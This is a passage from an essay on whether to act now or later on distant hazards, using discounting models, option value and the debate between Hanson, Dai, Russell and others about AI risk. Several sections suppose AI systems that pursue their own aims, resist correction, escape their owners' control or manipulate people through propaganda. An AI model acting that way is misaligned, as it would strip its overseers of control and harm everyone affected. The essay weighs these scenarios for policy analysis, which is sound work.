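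The argument depends on which rewards can arrive early. If only the sooner reward could arrive early during some period, waiting through that period without getting it makes it less attractive, and the bird should not switch to it. Dasgupta and Maskin also think that evolution gave animals an urge suited to typical conditions, which misleads them in unusual ones. Pigeons in laboratories face fixed delays, so they gain nothing by switching, but many that choose a larger, later helping of food switch to the smaller one as it gets close. In some experiments, the birds could peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few used it at first, but after many rounds a good number of the habitual switchers learned to.

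### Forecasts that get worse with distance

A different problem arises when the outcome is sure to come but nobody knows how good or bad it will be. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who care about the future exactly as much as the present but can't see it clearly. Such a person forms a forecast, s, of an event's value. The forecast is right on average but contains random error, and the error grows with distance. He also knows what events of that kind are usually like, and their average value is μ. His best estimate combines the two:

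estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

The number α is the variance of the error that each extra year adds, divided by the true variance among events of that kind. For an event happening now, D is 1 and he accepts the forecast. As t grows, D shrinks and his estimate moves towards μ. Most people treat unreliable instruments this way. If a cheap thermometer reads 45°C in an English garden, they conclude that the day is hot but cooler than 45°C.

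Gabaix and Laibson call the resulting behaviour "as-if discounting". When μ is zero, the formula multiplies every future value by D, so an economist who assumed the man saw the future clearly would conclude that he was an impatient, hyperbolic discounter, even though he doesn't mind when things happen.

Suppose now that the dam's dangerous year is forty years off. A one-in-ten chance of a thousand deaths gives an expected toll of 100, so its true value is −100. If α is 0.1, then D is 1/(1 + 0.1 × 40) = 0.2, and the man keeps only a fifth of the difference between the forecast and what is normal.

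| True value | What is normal (μ) | His estimate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | −20 |
| −100 | −50 | −60 |
| −10 | −50 | −42 |

If dams of this kind are usually harmless, he will estimate a toll of about 20 deaths. Reinforcing the wall would prevent a twentieth of them, saving one life, while the hospital could save three with the same money. If such dams usually have an expected toll of 50, he will estimate about 60 for this one, and the wall becomes exactly as good a use of the money as the hospital. The last row describes a much safer dam of the same dangerous kind. Its true expected toll is 10, but he can't see that from forty years away, so he estimates 42 and worries more than four times as much as he should.

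Gabaix and Laibson call this last effect "anti-discounting". The man's uncertainty justifies falling back on the harm that is normal for hazards like this one, which may be much worse than no harm. Doubt should therefore lower his concern if the forecast is worse than the norm and raise it if the forecast is better.

Gabaix and Laibson give reasons why μ will often be near zero. Good and bad events are both common, even pleasant ones use up time that people could have spent on something else, and people may judge an event against what they expected. These reasons suit events such as a trip to Philadelphia, one of their examples, but not a class made up only of hazards, which has no good events to offset the bad ones. The average for hazards can be close to zero only if nearly all of them are harmless or very unlikely. That is probably true of dams in any given year, so the man has good grounds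 for toning down an engineer's alarming forecast about 2066, but those grounds come from knowing something about dams.

The man will underestimate the danger of the worst dams and overestimate that of the safest, but his errors average to zero across all dams of the kind, and no other way of using the same information would give a smaller average squared error. Critics can't show that he judged badly by pointing to one neglected disaster. They would have to look at all the warnings he gave less than full weight, including the false alarms.

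This result depends on bell-shaped distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. But most disasters do little damage and a few do an enormous amount, so an extreme forecast is not such a strong sign of error. The man should still tone down the forecasts he hears, but keeping a fixed fraction of each may no longer be the best way.

Gabaix and Laibson also have a version in which people imagine the future piece by piece. If a distant event has ten important features and a person thinks of only two, his judgement reflects a fifth of what matters, and D is again 0.2. This offers a more charitable explanation for the sketchy pictures of the future that Böhm-Bawerk complained about in a passage Gabaix and Laibson quote. Imagining more distant events takes more effort, so up to a point it makes sense to leave out some of their features. This version assumes that the missing features are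 as likely to be good as bad. Gabaix and Laibson mention that people may be more likely to leave out the bad ones, which would make them too optimistic.

### What is normal for something like AI?

When D is 0.2, μ gets four-fifths of the weight. So when people can forecast less about AI, their estimate depends more on what they compare it with.

In the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen compares AI with printing and fossil fuels. He argues that nobody at the start of either age had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He grants that the printing press helped bring on religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Mao, but thinks that anyone replaying history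 would still want the press.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that a person can get almost any answer by choosing the comparison, so the choice needs an argument. None of the perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and he says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

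Both comparisons are weak. *Homo habilis* did not design *Homo erectus*, and where one species gradually turned into the other, there was nobody to wipe out. The record of inventions has the opposite flaw, because if one of them had killed everyone, no one would be left to count it. Even with weak comparisons, the two sides are not equal. Someone who considers the inventions nineteen times as good a guide as the species, and accepts both of Alexander's figures, would still start from a 5% chance of extinction, which is large when the harm is everybody's death.

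A better way to choose is to ask how the harm would come about. If the worry is that people will use AI to hurt each other, then printing, gunpowder and nuclear weapons are useful comparisons, and they suggest harm that is sometimes enormous but has so far stopped short of extinction. If the worry is that AI systems will pursue their own aims and resist correction, the printing press is a poor comparison, because a press does nothing without an operator. Invasive species or coups might be closer, though neither is very close. There need not be a single μ for AI, since it could cause harm in different ways.

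Cowen's comparison is also about whether a technology is worth having, which is a different question from whether to take precautions against its harms. When he says that fire and printing were worth having, he is weighing all their effects together, good and bad. But a town that is glad of fire may still be wise to pay for a fire brigade, whose value depends only on the damage it can prevent. Cowen seems to agree, since he supports constructive work on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and has funded some of it. He directs his agnosticism at proposals to halt or slow AI, so anyone who cites him as a reason to do nothing goes further than he does.

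### Counting the doubt once

People can also easily count the same uncertainty twice. Sozou's discount factor is the chance that nothing cancels the outcome, so it belongs in p, not in D, in the formula for the value of acting now. Suppose the engineer's one in ten is the chance of a burst in twenty years if nobody has replaced the dam by then, and the man's average estimate of the chance of replacement is 2% a year. The dam then has a 71% chance of still being there, so p falls from 0.1 to about 0.071. Reinforcing the wall would save about 3.6 lives, against the hospital's three, so the council should build. If the man also sets D at 0.71, on the ground that twenty years is a long time and anything could happen, he counts the chance of replacement twice. The benefit then drops to about 2.6 lives, and the work looks like a waste.

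If the engineer had already allowed for replacement in his one in ten, the man should not have adjusted it even once.

The same mistake is possible in Gabaix and Laibson's model. By lowering his estimate of the toll from 100 deaths to 20, the man has already accounted for his doubts about the forecast. If he multiplies by 0.2 again because the distant future is uncertain, he counts those doubts twice and arrives at 4. As-if discounting describes how his choices look to somebody who knows the true figure of 100, so he should not also apply it to his own estimate. If he has no pure time preference, his own D stays at 1.

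A hazard rate reduces the weight of a harm only by the chance that some other event will prevent it, so anyone who applies one should also be able to say what that event might be. For AI, it could be an international ban, a technical dead end, or a war that destroyed the chip factories, but not the passing of time alone. A person's own mortality doesn't count for much here, though it did for Rae's soldiers, because if the man below the dam dies of a heart attack before it fails, the flood will still kill the rest of the town.

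### Arguing from ignorance to safety

Alexander's essay calls the crudest form of this defence the "safe uncertainty fallacy". People commit it when they argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will turn out fine. He gives the example of an alien starship, a hundred miles long, approaching the Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what it was going to do.

He considers several ways of rescuing the argument. A low base rate for extinction would help, but it leads back to the choice of comparison. Listing a hundred things that the aliens could want, only one of which is killing everyone, doesn't establish a 1% risk, because the list could as easily contain fifty ways of killing everyone, and its items need not be equally likely. For the same reason, it isn't reassuring that every specific scenario is improbable. Twenty independent routes to disaster, with a 1%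 chance each, give about an 18% chance that at least one of them happens.

Another possible defence of discounting distant hazards is that a danger should count for nothing until somebody proves it is real. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence against it either.

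Alexander's own rule is not much better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a 50% chance, but that number depends on how one divides up the possibilities. If they are extinction and survival, extinction gets one chance in two. If they are extinction, decline and prosperity, it gets one in three. Ignorance alone doesn't justify either number, and it doesn't justify zero either. Alexander's actual estimate for AI is 33%, which he says he reached by thinking about the question for a long time.

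He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who expects a great deal of upheaval and doesn't say that AI will be fine because nobody can predict it. When people ask whether he would board a plane that might not be able to land, Cowen replies that staying on the ground is no longer possible. He argues that the long period of calm most living Americans have known is ending whatever anyone does about AI, and that more intelligence might help with other dangers. This argument about the alternatives could be right, but it also depends on forecasts. Cowen thinks the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and it is hard to see how he knows that if no one can foresee the long-run effects of such a technology.

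Cowen's stronger argument in the same post is that people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about an open future, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that goes on working. If he is right, forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic on average as well as noisy. That breaks Gabaix and Laibson's assumption that forecasts are right on average, and a careful listener should tone them down further than the formula says. But there are plausible biases the other way, including the tendency to leave out the bad parts when picturing the future. Anyone correcting for bias should have evidence that it runs in the direction claimed, perhaps from checking how earlier predictions of catastrophe by similar people turned out.

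### Excusing the driver

Even if none of these mistakes has been made, and a person's low concern about a distant hazard is pure as-if discounting, it isn't clear that the neglect is a good thing. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole ahead. She would lose 2 units of utility by swerving. Hitting such a pothole loses a driver 1 unit on average. Hitting this one would lose her 4, but it is so hard to judge from a distance that drivers typically expect to lose about 1.3. She keeps going and hits it. She made the best choice given what she could see, and nobody would infer that she was indifferent to her tyres, but she would have been better off if someone had told her how deep the hole was.

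For this reason, Gabaix and Laibson write that such discounting "does not have normative import", meaning that it is no guide to how much the future ought to count. The discounting would shrink if people knew more and vanish if they knew everything. Under this model, the driver is not to blame, but that does not make the result desirable, and a government would be wrong to treat the public's apparent discount rate as what the public really prefers. Gabaix and Laibson favour helping people to forecast better. They cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer in which older American workers learned how much their Social Security payments would rise if they delayed retirement. A year later, the share who had retired early was four percentage points lower.

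Uncertainty excuses people who can't get a clearer view of a distant hazard, but not those who could and refuse to. Learning more takes effort, and it can be reasonable to leave a remote question alone when the answer would change little. Gabaix and Laibson's model implies that people should make more effort when the stakes are high, and they report experiments by Gershman and Bhui that support this. The stakes of an AI catastrophe would be very high for everyone, but one citizen's opinion has almost no effect on whether it happens, so he has little incentive to form a careful one. Uncertainty is a weaker excuse for a minister or the head of an AI company, whose decisions could make a difference.

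It also matters whether the model is true of people. One prediction that distinguishes it from simple impatience is that people won't want to restrict their own future choices. In the model, people change their minds as an event approaches only because they can see it better, so they would be foolish to stop their better-informed future selves from choosing. Markets offer few products whose main purpose is to restrict the buyer, apart from things like personal trainers and apps that block distracting websites, and in most experiments people will pay little or nothing for such restrictions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge, people who don't realise they have present bias won't pay for restrictions either.

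Their other predictions are more useful. People should discount less when they have experience of the kind of choice they face or more time to think, and more when they are distracted or drunk. A deep preference for the present ought not to depend on such things. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova had people divide some tedious work between now and later, and those who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently. Monkeys offered rewards in an abstract computer task behave as though they discount the future at 10% per second, but they show hardly any discounting when the same choice takes the form of foraging. It is very unlikely that their preference for the present changes that much between tasks, and more likely that they understand foraging better than the computer task.

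These findings make the effect of vivid stories harder to interpret. Gabaix and Laibson cite work by Peters and Büchel in which people valued delayed rewards more when prompted to imagine the period in which they would receive them. A critic of complacency would say that imagining the period corrected a defect of feeling. On Gabaix and Laibson's account, it may have helped people forecast better from what they already knew. A detailed description of a disaster in 2050 could therefore make a reader as concerned about it as about one in 2030, even if the reader had never been biased.

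A distant hazard that is less serious than others of its kind would help distinguish noisy forecasts from a failure to feel the danger. Time to think, or experience with similar hazards, should make a person with noisy forecasts less worried about it, because he would rely less on what is typical of such hazards and more on the facts of this one. Neither should calm someone who had simply been failing to feel the danger. With AI, people have plenty of time to think but little relevant experience. They can become good judges of where the systems fail by using them every day, but nobody has lived through the catastrophe in question, so nobody has been able to compare a forecast of it with the result.

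## The defence from waiting: tractability and later solutions

The man below the dam might accept the engineer's forecast, care about a flood in twenty years as much as one next year, and still leave the wall alone because he expects somebody to do the job better later. Future engineers may know where the dam is weak, have stronger concrete, and work for a richer town. In the formula for the value of acting now, this belief lowers e, the share of the harm that only early work would remove.

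Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made similar arguments about AI since the 2000s. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he agreed that AI will one day deserve much effort, as anything that becomes a large part of the world does, but he objected to starting so early.

### What gets easier

His main reasons were that people will know more about the problem later, and that whoever saves resources now will have more to spend then. Hanson's *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) applies the second reason to money, arguing that a sum invested today will pay for far more analysis later than it would buy now.

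How much more work the money can buy later depends on the rate of return. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to do work of this kind, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies dangers that could end humanity, reckoned that ordinary investments grow by a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. At 3% a year, a job that costs 100 today would need only about 74 set aside now if the work started in ten years. Anyone who expects a ten-year wait to halve the amount needed now must expect better tools or knowledge to provide the rest of the saving.

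Knowledge could easily matter more than money. Ord imagines a woman who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She then learns that AI was never the biggest danger, that she had chosen an unimportant part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Had she waited, she would have known better what to work on. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He takes the danger very seriously, so waiting doesn't appeal only to sceptics.

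The defence's weak point is the idea that a late burst of spending can replace years of work. Hanson defended this idea in the discussion of *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post that the computer engineer Wei Dai drafted in 2017. He wrote that solving problems "is mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted." One reader answered that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output grows with the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, a job that takes ten people twenty years would take a hundred people ten years.

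Money spent late does better if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make. Ten independent teams are then nearly ten times as likely to find it as one team, as long as each team's chance is small.

Dai also asked who the advice to wait was for. A researcher who stays away from the problem this year does not increase the number of researchers available later. A funder can save money, but by the time the danger is obvious there will probably be plenty of money and too few qualified people to spend it on. This is a good objection to saving up for the same cause, but it doesn't show that the researcher or the money would do more good on this problem today than elsewhere.

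### Working on something nobody has built

Hanson also doubts that people can do much about a system before they have a design to look at. Engineers planning a nuclear power station ask what would happen if individual parts, or even pairs of parts, failed. Most of those failures never occur, so engineers do sometimes deal with problems nobody has seen, but they need a detailed design to work from. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or the police's invasions of privacy. Even if they had founded a field of nuclear war studies, it is hard to see what its members would have studied.

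He thinks that most dangers appear on a small scale first. Cars crash one at a time, and people learn to deal with crashes by studying them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he describes a taxi firm that hires an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to where the passengers were, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, made a similar point in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He compares worrying about evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars: "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This is reasonable as a remark about tractability, meaning how much of the expected harm a given amount of work would remove. Nobody can plan housing for a crowded Mars without knowing where the colonists will live or what they will build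 with, and the colonists will find those things much easier to work out.

Besides his point about tractability, Ng wrote that he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, which lowers p, and that the fear was distracting leaders from problems such as job losses, which raises C. Someone who rejects both judgements can still accept that it is hard to work on a machine before anyone knows how to build it.

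Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He thinks Ng's comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to send billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are investing heavily in more capable AI. He instead compares AI research to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people will breathe, drink or eat there.

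Overcrowding can wait until there is a colony, but the first settlers will need air as soon as they land, however they build their houses. The case for waiting to work on AI control depends on which of these problems it resembles. Russell thinks researchers can already see what is wrong with their method of giving a machine a fixed objective. They can't write down everything that people care about, and a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. If he is right, researchers knew enough about the design in 2019 to start working on the problem. Hanson would rather wait for systems that do concrete tasks where a loss of control matters, because controlling a technology has usually depended on knowing such details.

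### The asteroid due in 2069

Russell also replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. The right time to start depends on both when the danger arrives and how long the remedy takes to prepare and put in place. If a hazard is fifty years away and the remedy takes sixty, work on it is already overdue, but people could safely put off dealing with a hazard five years away if they were sure they could fix it in a year.

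Russell adds that nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. This uncertainty is a reason to start early even if the best guess is short. Suppose deflecting the asteroid will probably take ten years but has a 10% chance of taking forty. A government that starts in 2055 accepts a 10% chance of failure that it could have avoided by starting in 2029.

The example suits Russell's argument unusually well. Astronomers would know the asteroid's size and path, which are the kind of concrete details Hanson asks for. Deflecting it early would also be much easier. If we ignore the finer points of orbits, a push that changes the asteroid's speed by 2 centimetres a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres off course over ten years, roughly the radius of the Earth. With one year left, the push would have to be ten times as strong to move it as far. The asteroid therefore falls outside Hanson's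 argument, which is about problems that get easier to solve with time.

The asteroid example refutes the view that a danger can wait simply because it is fifty years off, but Hanson doesn't hold that view. He told AI Impacts that people should build a field just before they need it, starting when the time remaining roughly matches the time it takes to build.

### When nobody knows the date

Nobody knows when or whether dangerous AI will arrive, so a hazard with no fixed date may be a closer comparison. Suppose it has a 2% chance of arriving each year, and the remedy takes ten years to prepare. The remedy costs 100 if work starts now and 50 if it starts in ten years. The harm, H, is 1,000 in the same units, and a later harm counts as much as an earlier one.

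If work starts now, the remedy will be ready in ten years, and the chance that the hazard arrives first is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If work starts in ten years, the remedy will be ready in year twenty, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Waiting therefore adds about 15 percentage points to the risk of being too late. The delay makes a difference only if the hazard arrives between year ten and year twenty, because before then neither remedy would be ready, and afterwards both would be.

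Whether it is worth waiting depends on how much of the loss the remedy removes. If it removes a tenth, waiting adds 0.15 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 15 to the expected loss and saves 50, so it is better to wait. If it removes half, waiting adds 75 and saves the same 50, so it is better to start now. The two choices are equally good when the remedy removes about a third.

One might expect a slower remedy to strengthen the case for starting now. In this example it weakens it:

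| Lead time of the remedy | Chance of being late if work starts now | Chance of being late if work starts in ten years | Lost by waiting, if the remedy removes a tenth | Lost by waiting, if the remedy removes half | Saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 33% | 15 | 75 | 50 |
| 30 years | 45% | 55% | 10 | 50 | 50 |

A ten-year delay matters less when the remedy takes thirty years, because there is a good chance that the hazard will arrive first whatever anyone does. Even the better remedy then has at most an even chance of working. Delay can matter more when the date of the harm is known, as with an asteroid due in 2069. A defence that takes forty-five years would be ready in time if work had begun in 2019, but too late if it began in 2029. Russell's point about lead time is therefore strongest when people know roughly when the harm will come.

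Hanson would object to the constant 2% because he doesn't expect human-level AI to appear suddenly, fully formed. In the AI Impacts interview, he argues that if progress consists of many small steps, a forecast of two centuries might be wrong by 10% either way, and the chance of arrival next year is practically nil. He accepts that if AI could appear fully formed in any year, somebody who expected it in two centuries on average should see a 0.5% chance of it next year. He calls that chance "pretty high" and agrees that it would be a reason to do something now.

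Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean how much of progress comes in a few big jumps. As evidence that such jumps are rare, he points out that the best locomotives have improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, and that the most cited papers in every field receive only a small share of all citations. Neither example is very close to AI, though he thinks the history of computer science looks much the same. He also predicted that human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks far too long given later progress.

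Smooth progress alone would not make waiting safe. Clear warning signs would also have to appear early enough to leave time for a remedy. If the remedy takes ten years, people can safely wait for signs that appear fifteen years before the harm, but not for signs that appear only five years before.

### Reasons for urgency without a sudden takeoff

Hanson believes that the best argument for early work is still "foom", a scenario in which a single AI improves so suddenly that it overwhelms everyone else. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long defended it. Hanson accepts that if foom is coming, only work done beforehand can help. He is puzzled that so many people reject the scenario and still treat AI risk as an urgent priority.

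Dai wrote his post to answer this, and gave four reasons, none of which depends on a single AI taking over. One concerns Hanson's belief that ordinary institutions will keep AIs in check. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson compares an AI escaping its owner's control to a coup by a company's managers, and argues that competition and liability insurance limit such harms. Dai replies that property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between AIs and people, however many competing AIs there are. Even if property rights do survive, he thinks AIs might gain control of most of the economy over a period that seems long to them but short to us. Superintelligent systems might also soon follow human-level ones and be good enough at propaganda to manipulate people's minds, even if their property was secure.

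These dangers would make H larger, but they don't alone show that work done now is better than work done in ten years. Dai's remaining reason bears more directly on timing. Giving an AI the right values adds a requirement that will probably make it slower to design and more expensive to run. If the first human-level systems don't have the right values, later ones that do may never catch up. The remedy would then have to be ready before those first systems were in use, so a warning that came with them would be too late.

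Hanson replied that the speed of change matters less than whether people get enough warning and can move resources in time. Dai thought it would be "pretty hopeless" to wait for a clear ten-year warning before starting, because the safest designs seem to depend on hard philosophical problems that might take a century to solve. Hanson doubted that solving those problems would be much use, and expected the productive work to start once people could see the systems. Neither had much evidence about how long the work would take, which matters most here. Dai also admitted that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, though he thought his own reasons didn't depend on it.

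Another participant in the discussion suggested that, if sudden and gradual progress are equally likely, people who are already willing to pay should prepare for the sudden case, because nobody else will have time to. If progress is gradual, the warning signs will persuade reluctant funders, and there might be ten times as much money. Even somebody who agrees with most of what Hanson says could accept this argument, provided that something useful can be done in advance.

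### Recognising the signal

Hanson told AI Impacts that in the meantime somebody should always be asking whether the time has come, which requires a few people who know the subject. A dozen might be enough, and a hundred probably would be. They could keep a list of what AI still can't do and tell everyone else when it gets short.

He fears that more publicity than this would backfire. Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that now is the time to colonise space, and people have learned to ignore them. He thinks people who keep hearing that the robots are coming may likewise respond slowly when it is true.

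Yudkowsky thinks the signal Hanson is waiting for will never come. He points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door, but it tells everybody at once that they can leave the building without looking foolish. In experiments that Latané and Darley published in 1968, smoke poured into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who took no notice. Yudkowsky expects every sign of advanced AI to be like the smoke, with experts disagreeing about what the sign means until advanced AI exists. Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

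This is a serious problem for a society that waits for everyone to agree before acting together. It is less of a problem for a funder or a research group, which can respond to early signs without everyone else's permission. The examples also come from inventions that arrived sooner than expected. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it was, and the space enthusiasts have spent half a century expecting advances too soon. If the signs are ambiguous, people may start too early as well as too late.

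His demand for a schedule is harder to answer. He says that anyone who seriously planned to start later on a danger thirty years away would be able to say what needed doing, and when. The man below the dam could do this if he planned to start reinforcing the wall as soon as a crack appeared, and had checked that he could finish before the crack spread. If he can't say what would make him start, he is more like the man who plans every year to pay for the precaution the following year.

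### What nobody can undo

Economists have a more formal argument for waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year examined irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. They showed that if a person may learn more about the land's value later, leaving it alone for now has an extra benefit. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

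Suppose a town can fell an old forest for a profit of 60 this year or 55 next year. Left standing, the forest is worth either nothing or 100, with equal chances, and the town will find out which within a year. Felling it now gains 60 and destroys something worth 50 on average, for an expected net gain of 10. Felling it next year regardless of what the town learns would bring an expected net gain of only 5. But if the town waits and fells the forest only if it proves worthless, it has a half chance of gaining 55, which is worth 27.5. Being able to use the news therefore adds 22.5 to the value of waiting.

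The same reasoning can justify delaying action on a distant hazard, since the council can't get its money back once it has poured the concrete. The economist William Nordhaus favoured a similar policy on climate change for somewhat different reasons. He recommended a carbon tax that starts low and rises over the decades, because money invested elsewhere in the economy earns a good return at first, while the damage from warming mostly comes later. The tax still begins at once, so his policy doesn't support doing nothing.

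In the forest example, the action is irreversible, but with many hazards the result of doing nothing is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, take the example of a lake that is filling with nutrients from sewage. If the pollution goes on too long, the trout may die out and another species may take their place, so that the trout never return even after the water is clean. An authority that controls the pollution can let it resume if the controls turn out to be unnecessary, but one that waits and loses the trout can't reverse the loss with a later policy.

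Suppose that treating the sewage costs 10 this year and 50 over the years that follow, and that there is an even chance that untreated sewage will wipe out trout worth 100. The town will learn in a year whether the trout are vulnerable, but if they are, a year of untreated sewage will already have doomed them. The town should therefore start treatment now and decide in a year whether to continue, for the same reason that it should leave the forest standing. This plan costs 10 plus an even chance of 50 more, or 35 on average, and prevents an average loss of 50. Committing now to treatment for the whole period would prevent the same loss but cost 60, which is more than the loss itself.

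Option value therefore favours whichever choice leaves more options open. This can be hard to judge, because precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment with only one use, such as fishing fleets. With AI, it depends on the precaution. A hundred researchers' salaries can't be recovered once paid, but they are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe, and the funder can stop paying them next year, whereas human extinction would be permanent. A ban on a whole technology is harder to judge, because a parliament can repeal it but that may not be easy, and some of the lost benefits would never be recovered.

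*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But it can fail when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

### Which jobs can wait

Ord divides preparation into several kinds of work, and argues that some are much better done early. If people are working on the wrong problem, it is better to find out sooner. Training is useful for longer when it comes at the start of a career. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of their work later. None of this requires knowing exactly what the danger will look like, because skills, money and colleagues are useful in most versions of it.

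Ord thought that an hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much in the early years, while an hour of specific research might be worth only a tenth as much. If these rough guesses are anywhere near right, choosing which work to do early matters more than deciding how much to do.

Ord made some exceptions. Early research on a specific danger can show whether it is real, make the subject respectable to other academics, and give a new movement something definite to talk about. Some work also has to happen in order, just as builders must finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next. Ord called this serial depth, and he was less sure of its importance than of anything else on his list, since the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. This matters to the argument between Hanson and Dai. If safety research is a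 chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before, extra staff can't do much to shorten it, though a late push could work if the chain is only two years long.

Ord was planning for a danger he thought was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading researchers gave the same chance by 2050. Hanson expected it to take a century or more, and thought it absurd to build a field that far ahead. They seem to disagree more about how much time there is than about how to time the work. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord still thought human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, so the choice of what to do first still mattered in practice.

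### If everybody waits

All these arguments for waiting assume that people will be better placed to act later. Fisher and Hanemann point out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that in Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does about the land. The town with the forest only has to wait a year to learn more. But people usually learn how to strengthen a dam because someone studies dams and someone else pays for the research.

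People do sometimes develop useful knowledge without thinking about the hazard. Builders want better concrete, so it will probably improve even if nobody thinks about this particular dam. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their systems controllable. One reader of Dai's post said that a completely uncontrollable AI is no good to anyone, but that giving an AI fully human values is a different and probably much harder problem. But a company has less reason to fix a fault that will appear only when its systems are powerful enough to resist correction, since customers won't notice it before then.

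Suppose that reinforcing the dam this year would save 25 lives on average if nobody did the work later. The council thinks there is a 90% chance that a future council will do the same work in time. Acting now makes a difference only in the other 10% of cases, so it saves 2.5 lives on average. The hospital could save 3 with the same money, so the council decides to wait. If the chance were 80%, waiting would be wrong, because reinforcing the dam now would save 5 lives on average. Waiting saves more lives only if the chance is above 88%, so the council needs to be quite confident that a future council, whose members may not have been elected yet, will do the work.

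The next council can make the same calculation, and so can the one after that. If they all decide to wait, nobody reinforces the dam, and the chance that the first council put at 90% was really zero. The first council saved 3 lives when it could have saved 25. Its reasoning is sound for one council if others behave differently, but they can't all adopt it. The same applies to people living at the same time, such as funders who each leave a problem to the others, or members of the public who count on technological progress to solve it.

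Most people can still leave most distant hazards to others, as long as someone is working on them. Hanson's dozen watchers are a partial answer, because they would free everyone else to do other things. But watchers can only report when it is time to start work. The people who then do the work will need training from someone who has already learned enough to teach them.

AI poses a further difficulty that dams do not. Engineers can learn about concrete without making a flood more likely, but the AI systems Hanson wants to examine come out of the same research that may create the danger. His plan works only if companies build systems advanced enough to learn from but not yet advanced enough to do irreparable harm, and if researchers study them during that interval. Anyone relying on this plan can check now who is training those researchers and who will pay them.

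## The defence that present harms have the better claim

Whatever it expects of future engineers, the council may leave the wall alone because its hospital is full and money spent on the wall can't also pay for nurses. In the formula, C stands for this opportunity cost.

A person who makes this defence can accept everything the engineer says, including that the flood is likely, terrible and preventable. He can also care as much about people in twenty years' time as about people today. He only has to think that the next sum of money would do more good at the hospital.

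### The next sum of money

Suppose the council has four equal sums to spend. Each does less good than the one before, because the engineers fix the weakest stretch of wall first and the doctors treat the most urgent cases first.

| Lives saved by | First sum | Second sum | Third sum | Fourth sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing the dam | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Treating patients | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

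The hospital does more good at every step, but the council should not give it everything. Four sums at the hospital save 19 lives, while three at the hospital and one at the dam save 22. So showing that the hospital matters more does not show that the dam should get nothing.

The argument works once the council has reinforced the first stretch. Reinforcing a second stretch would save 2.5 lives and the hospital could save 3 with the same money, so the council should stop building even though the dam is still dangerous. People who say that present harms should come before distant ones seldom say whether they object to spending on the first stretch or the second.

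### The dispute of 2023

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on 30 May 2023, the day the statement came out. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They meant growing inequality, governments and companies that use AI to limit people's freedom, and anyone who uses it recklessly or maliciously.

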